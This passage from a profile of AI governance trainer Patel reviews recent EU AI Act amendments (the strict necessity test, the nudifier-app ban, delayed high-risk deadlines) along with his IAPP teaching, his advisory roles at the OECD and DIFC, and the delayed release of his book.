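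Patel's other main points have held up too. Kingsley Napley (2026), another law firm, reported that the Council had restored the "strict necessity" test for using sensitive personal data, including when a company uses it to detect and correct bias. The new prohibition covers "nudifier" apps, which make intimate images from ordinary ones, and applies from 2 December 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*. The high-risk rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law now start on 2 August 2028, as the software vendor BigID explains in *EU AI Act Amendments*.

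Patel's cheat sheet is therefore a reliable record of the negotiations but no longer a guide to the law. The delay also temporarily weakens his reply to Dotan, because the deadline that governance teams can point to is now further away. In *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis still advises companies to keep mapping and classifying their AI systems. ByrneWallace Shields, another law firm, warns in *AI Act Amendments Approved* against treating the extra time as a pause.

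### Teaching, advisory roles and the book

Patel teaches the course for the IAPP's AI Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. The IAPP also lists four of his conference sessions from 2024 and 2025. Three were about the AI Act or building a governance programme around it, including one billed as explaining the law in ten simple graphics, and the fourth was about making an existing programme more mature. In June 2025, he gave an opening keynote on the fundamentals of enterprise AI governance at the Responsible AI Summit. His biographies also mention training and keynotes for thousands of professionals at banks, drug companies and government bodies, but don't list the clients.

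Recent biographies, including the one for ISG, call him a "Board Member" at the IAPP. This almost certainly refers to the IAPP's Research Advisory Board, where the association's own page lists him as a member from 2024 to 2026. The board of directors is a separate body, and the announcements of new directors in IAPP (2024), IAPP (2025) and IAPP (2026) name ten people, none of them Patel.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists him on its AI policy site as a business stakeholder in its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, so he advises governments that may regulate his industry. He is also on the AI and privacy advisory committee of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a financial zone with its own data protection law, but the evidence for that is his own biographies.

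Patel has been writing a book, *Fundamentals of AI Governance*, in his spare time. He describes it as a visual guide to putting AI governance into practice, with more than 150 cheat sheets. The newsletter offers readers a pre-order discount. In November 2025 The Road to Accountable AI gave the book's release date as early 2026, but by April 2026 the date had moved to September. No evidence of its release and no independent review had turned up by early December.
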